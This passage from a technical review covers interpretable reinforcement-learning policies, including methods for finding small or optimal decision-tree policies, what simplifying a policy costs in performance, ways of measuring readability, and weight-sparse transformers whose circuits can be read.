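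In a task that involves making items in the right order, one version of the method matched VIPER's return with an average tree depth of 3.9, compared with 6 for VIPER. The largest version of that task has ten yes-or-no features, which give 1,024 states. The CartPole trees were only two levels deep.

Training is the main obstacle to larger tasks. In their workshop paper, Kohler and colleagues note that methods which optimise trees directly give simpler policies than imitation but can be unstable. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tested this in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, using seven classification problems, each with 16 data points and two features. A tree of depth 2 could solve each problem perfectly, but neither of the two neural training methods consistently found the best tree.

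The network has to choose an action without seeing the state or remembering its earlier choices, and how to learn such policies reliably is an open problem. The failures have been traced mainly to using neural networks to approximate the policy and its Q-values. Tables would avoid the approximation, but they need an entry for every set of feature ranges. With d features, p possible thresholds per test and up to M tests in a row, there may be as many as (2pd)^M sets. For CartPole's four features and three thresholds, that is 13,824 sets for three tests and about 191 million for six.

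### Searching for the best tree of a fixed size

If the transition probabilities are known, a program can search for the best tree of a given size and prove that no better one exists. Vos and Verwer call their method OMDT, for "optimal MDP decision trees". It expresses the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can handle such programs. The solver looks for the largest possible value of

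Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

where x(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. For every state, these numbers must satisfy

Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, the first sum is over the actions in s, and the second is over all states s′ and actions a′ that could lead to s. The equation requires the policy to leave each state as often as it enters it. Further constraints give each node of the tree one test and each leaf one action, and require x(s, a) to be 0 unless the tree sends s to a leaf with action a.

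The designer fixes the tree's size in advance. At depth 3, the solver chooses seven tests and eight actions to maximize only the return, so using leaves on states the policy never reaches would not help. It also optimizes all the tests together, whereas VIPER builds its trees one test at a time. In a task based on the odd-number rule with two features, OMDT found a perfect tree, while VIPER scored 0.34.

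Vos and Verwer tested depth-3 trees on 13 tasks with between 16 and 2,424 states. On eight of them, the trees came close to the best possible policy of any size. In a navigation task, a tree with seven tests did as well as the 68-test tree that copies the optimal policy exactly. Within two hours, the solver proved that its tree was the best of its size on seven tasks. The smallest task took two seconds, but the number of variables grows with the number of states, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially. On the largest task, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, OMDT scored only 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER scored 0.80.

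*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores et al., October 2025) divides the search into smaller steps. It starts with any policy and calculates the value of each state. With those values fixed, it looks for the tree that chooses the best actions, then recalculates the values for the new tree and repeats. Because the values are fixed, the program can evaluate a proposed tree on each state separately, so it can use several processors at once. It also has to search only over the tree's tests and actions, not over separate variables for every state.

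This makes each step much faster. On a model of the FireWire communication protocol with 4,093 states, a standard solver took 11,528 seconds for one step, while SPOT's search took 15.9 seconds on ten processor cores. The largest task had 7,958 states. The designer again fixes the tree's depth, which was 3 or 4 in the experiments.

Faster steps did not always lead to better trees. With an hour for each method, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine tasks at depth 3 and on seven at depth 4. At depth 3 on the FireWire model, SPOT scored about −0.01 when it started from a random policy, but 0.64 when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. Even if SPOT finds the best tree at every step, it may not end with the best tree of that size. Xiong and colleagues prove that it reaches an optimal policy only if a tree of the chosen size can represent one, and a small tree often cannot.

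OMDT and SPOT need a finite list of states and the exact transition probabilities. CartPole's state is continuous, and dividing each of its four features into just 20 intervals would give 160,000 states, about 20 times as many as in SPOT's largest test. The same division of HalfCheetah's 17 features would give about 10²² states. Ringer and Tokic's pruning method and VIPER need only a teacher and a simulator, so they can handle HalfCheetah, though the trees they start from are far too large to read.

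## What a smaller policy costs in performance

OMDT and SPOT fix the size of a tree and look for the highest return it can achieve. An engineer may prefer to fix the performance that the task requires and look for the smallest tree that achieves it. If V* is the best expected return from the starting state under any policy, and V(T) is the expected return under tree T, the problem is to find the tree with the fewest nodes such that

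V(T) ≥ V* − ε

Any tree that meets this condition is ε-optimal. With ε = 0, the tree must be as good as the best possible policy, and a larger ε may allow a smaller tree.

Let B(n) be the best return of any tree with at most n nodes. B(n) cannot fall as n grows, because a higher limit still permits all the smaller trees. The best small tree therefore never beats the best large one, and the return lost by keeping a tree small depends on how large n must be for B(n) to come within ε of V*. In practice, researchers compare trained policies, which may be far from the best of their size. For example, the LunarLander tree outscored Ringer and Tokic's neural network, so the network was well short of V*.

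### Leaving out decisions that hardly matter

Kinská and colleagues address this problem with dtControl2+ε, released in July 2026. Finding the smallest tree exactly would take too long, so the program uses heuristics to find a small tree and a model checker to make sure that the tree is good enough:

1. Use the model checker Storm to compute V* and an optimal policy.
2. For each state, list several actions that keep the policy optimal instead of just one, so that neighbouring states are more likely to share an action.
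3. Drop the states in which the choice of action makes little or no difference.
4. Fit a tree to the remaining states. Give more weight to states where a mistake would cost more, and stop adding tests once the states at a node mostly agree on an action.
5. Use Storm to compute the tree's value. If it is more than ε below V*, go back to step 4 with a stricter stopping rule.
6. Try replacing each test that leads to two leaves with a single leaf, and compute the value of each resulting tree. Keep the replacement that costs least, and repeat until any further replacement would put the tree more than ε below V*.

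In step 2, actions that are each optimal can fail in combination. Suppose two adjoining rooms each have an exit. A robot in either room can leave directly, or go to the other room and leave from there. Either action gets the robot out with probability 1 if it acts sensibly afterwards, but a robot that always goes to the other room never gets out. The program therefore keeps only optimal actions that have some chance of bringing the robot closer to its goal. Where every action is equally good, it also allows a random choice. A robot that chooses at random in both rooms will eventually leave, so a tree with the single node "choose at random" is optimal for this task.

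In step 3, the program drops states that the policy never reaches, states where every available action is acceptable, and states from which all routes lead to the same later state. It also drops a state if the results of the best and worst behaviour from then on differ by less than ε. For instance, if ε is 0.001 and the robot will reach its goal with a probability between 0.9990 and 0.9995 whatever it does, the program can drop that state. The losses from dropping these states do not add up over an episode, because the difference covers everything the robot might do after reaching the state.

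Pruning by visit counts estimates the effect of each cut from a limited number of episodes. Storm instead calculates the policy's value from the transition probabilities, which accounts for events too rare to appear in a simulation. But this requires a complete model of the system, so dtControl2+ε cannot work directly on an Atari game or on CartPole's continuous state.

### The robot on the hillside

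Kinská and colleagues illustrate the method with their robot on a hillside, which has to reach a repair site and sometimes slides south. The earlier program, dtControl 2, needed a tree of 33 nodes to represent an optimal policy. The robot never enters the column x = 0 under that policy, so the tree can omit instructions for it. Omitting them and making similar reductions left 21 nodes, with no loss of performance.

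With ε = 0.001, the tree shrank to five nodes (two tests and three leaves). They form a rule that is easy to remember: go up to the top edge, then right to the edge, then down. The rule is slightly worse than the optimal policy because it sends the robot up in places where moving right would be safer, and the robot may slide down into an obstacle. On average, this adds at most one failure per thousand missions.

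The guarantee holds only when the robot starts from its usual cell. If someone moves the robot to the column x = 0, neither of the smaller trees is guaranteed to choose sensible actions.

Because ε is an absolute amount, it also has to suit the task. Suppose the best policy for a vehicle has a collision probability of 0.0001. With ε = 0.01, a tree with a collision probability of 0.0101 would be acceptable, although it causes about a hundred times as many collisions. If the task is to maximise a probability that cannot exceed ε, every policy is ε-optimal, so the pruning procedure returns a trivial tree.

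### Results on 38 benchmarks

Kinská and colleagues tested the program on 38 benchmarks, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They ran 12 configurations on each and kept the smallest tree. They count a tree as explainable if it has at most 15 nodes. The program found such a tree for 15 benchmarks with ε = 0, for 28 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and for 30 with ε = 0.01.

The increase from 15 to 28 small trees overstates the benefit of allowing a loss of one in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶). For ten benchmarks, the program returned no tree at ε = 0 because small numerical errors made Storm's policy fail a second check for exact optimality. Four of those ten still needed more than 15 nodes at ε = 10⁻⁶, so these failures explain at most six of the 13 additional small trees. In at least seven cases, the allowance itself reduced the tree to 15 nodes or fewer.

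A tree with 15 nodes has eight leaves, and respondents in Piltaver and colleagues' study did not, on average, find trees with up to 11 leaves difficult. But those trees sorted animals by familiar features, while dtControl2+ε trees, which nobody has tested on readers, may branch on weighted sums or conditions copied from the model's code.

With ε = 0.01, the program needed only one node for 18 of the benchmarks. But it still needed between 147 and 435 nodes for three of the four benchmarks of a protocol that lets several processes agree on a common value.

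Much of the reduction came from dropping states. On average, fewer than 1% of a model's states remained after step 3, and turning off most of these state reductions more than doubled the size of the trees. Pruning then removed 16% to 58% of the nodes on average, depending on the settings.

The strongest competitor was dtNESt, from *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025). It takes a tree from dtControl 2, searches for smaller replacements for parts of it, and uses the result as a new starting point. The best dtControl2+ε trees were at most half the size of dtNESt's on 23 of the 38 benchmarks. Kinská and colleagues allowed dtNESt no loss in performance, because when they allowed some, it mostly failed and sometimes produced larger trees.

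### Different tasks, different costs

dtNESt relies on an earlier program, dtPaynt, to find the smaller replacements. Andriushchenko and colleagues built dtPaynt to find the best tree of a given depth, as they did for their small maze. For each depth, dtPaynt first ignores the limit and computes the best policy of any size. If a logic solver can fit that policy into a tree of the required depth, the search is over. Otherwise, the program divides the possible trees into two groups, for example by the value of one threshold, and computes the best policy for each group, again without requiring it to fit into a tree. If even that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the program can discard the whole group.

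Given enough time, this method finds the best tree of the chosen depth. Within 20 minutes it usually finds a good tree but cannot prove that no better one exists. The table compares its trees with trees that represent an optimal policy exactly. A score of 0 corresponds to acting at random and 1 to the best possible policy.

| Task | Reduction in the number of tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 16-fold | 1.00 |
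| Rabin's mutual exclusion protocol | 2-fold | 1.00 |
| Consensus protocol | 38-fold | 0.93 |
| Maze | 25-fold | 0.76 |
| Pac-Man | 24-fold | 0.76 |

A 16-fold reduction in tree size lost no performance in the inventory task, while a 25-fold reduction in the maze lost about a quarter of the possible improvement over random actions. A tree's size is therefore a poor predictor of how much performance would be lost by shrinking it. Andriushchenko and colleagues used dtPaynt to shrink parts of an existing tree for a communication protocol with 1.5 million states. This reduced the tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the optimal performance.

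The size of the tree also depends on which tests it may use. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) describes a model of a fruit-picking game for which the default method produces a tree with 15 layers. The policy that Storm computes makes arbitrary choices, and the standard tests do not suit the game. Fixing only one of these problems was not enough to get a small tree. Searching over many policies and allowing tests for which kind of fruit is most plentiful produced, within a minute, a small tree that picks whichever kind has the most left.

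These programs all need a model with known probabilities. The exhaustive search of Demirović and colleagues needs only a simulator, but the simulator must be deterministic, and the designer must restrict the thresholds to a fixed set of values.

### When one node is enough

The most extreme reduction among the 38 benchmarks is in a mutual exclusion problem, where five processes compete for a resource that only one may use at a time. The policy is a scheduler that decides which process moves next. The goal is for process 1 to reach a certain stage on its way to the resource. The table compares node counts for this case and two others.

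| System | dtControl 2 | dtNESt | dtControl2+ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion, five processes | 171,373 | No tree | 1 |
| Ten processes passing tokens | 1,317 | 719 | 1 |
| Two stations sharing a cable | 125 | 25 | 5 with ε = 10⁻⁶, 3 with ε = 0.01 |

With the single node for mutual exclusion, the scheduler moves process 1 from stage 1 to stage 2 whenever it can, and otherwise chooses at random. Under this rule, process 1 reaches the required stage with probability 1.

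Most of the 171,373 nodes recorded decisions that could not affect the result. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found a one-node policy for the same system in 2025. They also showed that after removing unreachable states and states with only one available action, dtControl needs only 1,258 tests, or 2,517 nodes, a reduction of almost 99%. Getting from 2,517 nodes to one requires a different policy that is just as good.

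The one-node policy is as easy to read as a policy can be, but it does not explain why process 1 always succeeds, even when the scheduler chooses at random among the other moves. Understanding that requires studying the protocol, because the success comes from the rules that the five processes follow, which are part of the system and not of the policy. The node also does not list when each action is available, which is information the scheduler needs.

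The goal in the token system is to end up with exactly one token, which the processes achieve with probability 1 however the scheduler behaves. The scheduling therefore makes no difference, although the 1,317-node tree might lead a reader to think it was intricate.

A larger allowance ε may remove a useful branch from the tree. In the example of two stations sharing a cable, the policy schedules the stations so that both deliver their messages as quickly as possible. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the five-node tree still has a branch for collisions between messages. With ε = 0.01, this branch disappears because it has little effect on the average time, although an engineer investigating a collision would want to see it.

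### Comparing trees, formulas and networks

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 policies trained to imitate neural networks. These included linear policies (which use only weighted sums of the features), ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks. The trees had nominal sizes of 4 to 128 nodes, and the networks ranged from 2×2 to 16×16. About 35,000 of the policies were for simple control tasks such as CartPole, 5,000 were for simulated robots, and only 400 were for Atari games.

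The researchers measured how long each policy took to choose an action and how many bytes its program occupied. At first, these measurements were almost the same for policies of the same kind, whatever their size, because standard software does most of the work inside efficient library routines. The researchers therefore rewrote each policy as a plain Python program that performs one operation at a time. For example, a linear policy for MountainCar becomes three weighted sums of position and velocity, one for each action, followed by comparisons to find the largest.

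Trees were faster than networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree. But a network's program could be shorter than the program for a tree with a similar number of parameters, because the tree's program has to include every branch. This agrees with Lipton's point about compact networks and deep trees.

No kind of policy was best for every task. By both measures, the best compromise between simplicity and return was a network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. In LunarLander, simplifying the policy reduced the return only once the policy became very simple. In Pong, only the simpler policies reached the pass mark. Since B(n) cannot fall as n grows, the more complex policies probably failed because of how the researchers trained them.

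Some fairly simple policies also passed in HalfCheetah, but the pass mark there was 3,000, while Ringer and Tokic's neural network scored 8,898. A policy can therefore "solve" the task while scoring far lower than a larger one can.

None of the policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 features and 18 actions. Even a linear policy needs 180 × 18 = 3,240 weights, too many for a person to understand easily. A readable policy may still exist, because the researchers tried a limited range of sizes and trained few policies for Atari games. A tree that tests a few well-chosen quantities, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, might do better than one that tests the positions of objects separately.

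### Whether time and length measure readability

Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, which found that trees are easier to understand than equations and that size matters within each kind of model. They also found that networks with worse scores took longer to verify. But verification time is another measure of computation, and agreement on such broad comparisons does not show that the measures can predict which of two particular policies a person will find easier to understand.

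Running time on a processor probably understates the advantage of trees over networks for someone working by hand. A processor takes about as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them, whereas a person can see immediately that −0.056 is less than 0 but needs some time to multiply it by 22.592. A LunarLander network with two layers of four units requires 64 multiplications per action. At ten seconds each, these would take a person more than ten minutes, while following seven tests in a tree would take under a minute.

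Program length can also be a misleading measure of how easy a policy is to understand. In experiments by Huysmans and colleagues, people answered fastest and most accurately with decision tables, which may take more space than trees because they repeat conditions. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, each new concept slowed people down about six times as much as an extra line.

The measures also depend on the task. Kohler and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the scores of good policies, and the number of features in the state accounted for 81% of the importance in predicting running time. Part of this link is automatic, because a linear policy or a network multiplies every feature by a weight, even when the task is easy to understand.

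### Tasks where simplicity may cost nothing

Some researchers argue that simplicity need not reduce performance at all. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved such a result for mazes where the obstacles are axis-aligned boxes, every move carries a penalty of 1, and an agent that bumps into an obstacle stays where it is. Any such maze with k obstacles in d dimensions has an optimal policy that is a tree with a depth of order log k + 2^d, where the tree may use slanted tests.

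The proof is easiest to follow in two dimensions. Extend every edge of every obstacle into a line across the maze, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each of which is either completely free or completely blocked. From any point s in a free rectangle, the agent can walk straight to each of the corners. Mansour and colleagues show that at least one shortest route to the goal goes through a corner and then continues from corner to corner. The number of steps from s to the goal is therefore

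min [ d(s, c) + D(c) ]

where the minimum is over the corners c of the rectangle, d(s, c) is the number of steps from s to c, and D(c) is the number from c to the goal. A tree can find the right rectangle by repeated halving, first horizontally and then vertically, and needs three more tests to choose among the four corners.

Each path through this tree is short, but the whole tree may be very large. With k obstacles, there are up to 2k + 1 lines in each direction, and so up to (2k + 2)² rectangles. The table ignores the special treatment of points exactly on a line.

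| Obstacles | Rectangles | Tests on one path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 484 | about 13 |
| 100 | up to 40,804 | about 19 |

Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth, so they count the second tree as only slightly more complex than the first. But reading the whole policy would mean working through tens of thousands of rectangles. A smaller optimal tree may exist, since the theorem gives only an upper limit on the depth needed. Kohler and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that Mansour and colleagues treat the policy as interpretable because it is a tree, without showing that anyone could understand it.

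The theorem also depends on the simplicity of the mazes. The term 2^d is 4 in two dimensions but 131,072 in 17, the number of features in HalfCheetah. The proof allows only one kind of uncertainty, a fixed chance that the agent stays where it is, which does not change the best route. The theorem does not apply to the robot on the hillside, because the robot may slide into an obstacle and fail, and its best route depends on that risk. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' slippery maze, reducing the depth from 4 to 2 caused a small but definite loss in performance.

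Kohler and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mania, Guy and Recht, whose experiments showed that linear policies can solve standard simulated robot tasks. A linear policy for HalfCheetah has 17 × 6 = 102 weights and is far simpler in form than a large neural network. With patience, a person could calculate one action from it. But each joint's torque depends on 17 weighted features at once, and in the apartment experiments, people who saw just eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions.

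These results show that good performance does not always require a large neural network. Mansour and colleagues note that nobody knows how much performance an interpretable policy must give up on tasks such as Go and protein folding, because there may be a good interpretable policy that nobody has found. Proving that a small policy must perform worse requires a mathematical argument or a complete search, and a complete search is feasible only for small problems.

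### Larger networks with more readable parts

A larger neural network can be easier to understand if most of its weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit was connected to few others.

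The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they froze every other part at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

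Gao and colleagues varied the total number of weights and the number of non-zero weights separately. When they kept the total fixed and set more weights to zero, the circuits became smaller but the predictions got worse. When they kept the number of non-zero weights fixed and made the network larger, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. A larger network has more possible positions for the same number of connections, and each unit has fewer of them. Similarly, a tree may need fewer nodes when more kinds of test are available.

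Some of the circuits are small enough to explain in full. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the network, one unit detects the opening mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later layer finds the detected mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

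A sparse model with readable circuits needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal capability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They examined three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also acknowledge that a small circuit can still be hard to understand, because one node may take part in several unrelated tasks.

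*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers. A reader would still have to combine these explanations to understand what the model does. Gao and colleagues expect that, even on optimistic assumptions, the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, and that people might need automated help to understand them.
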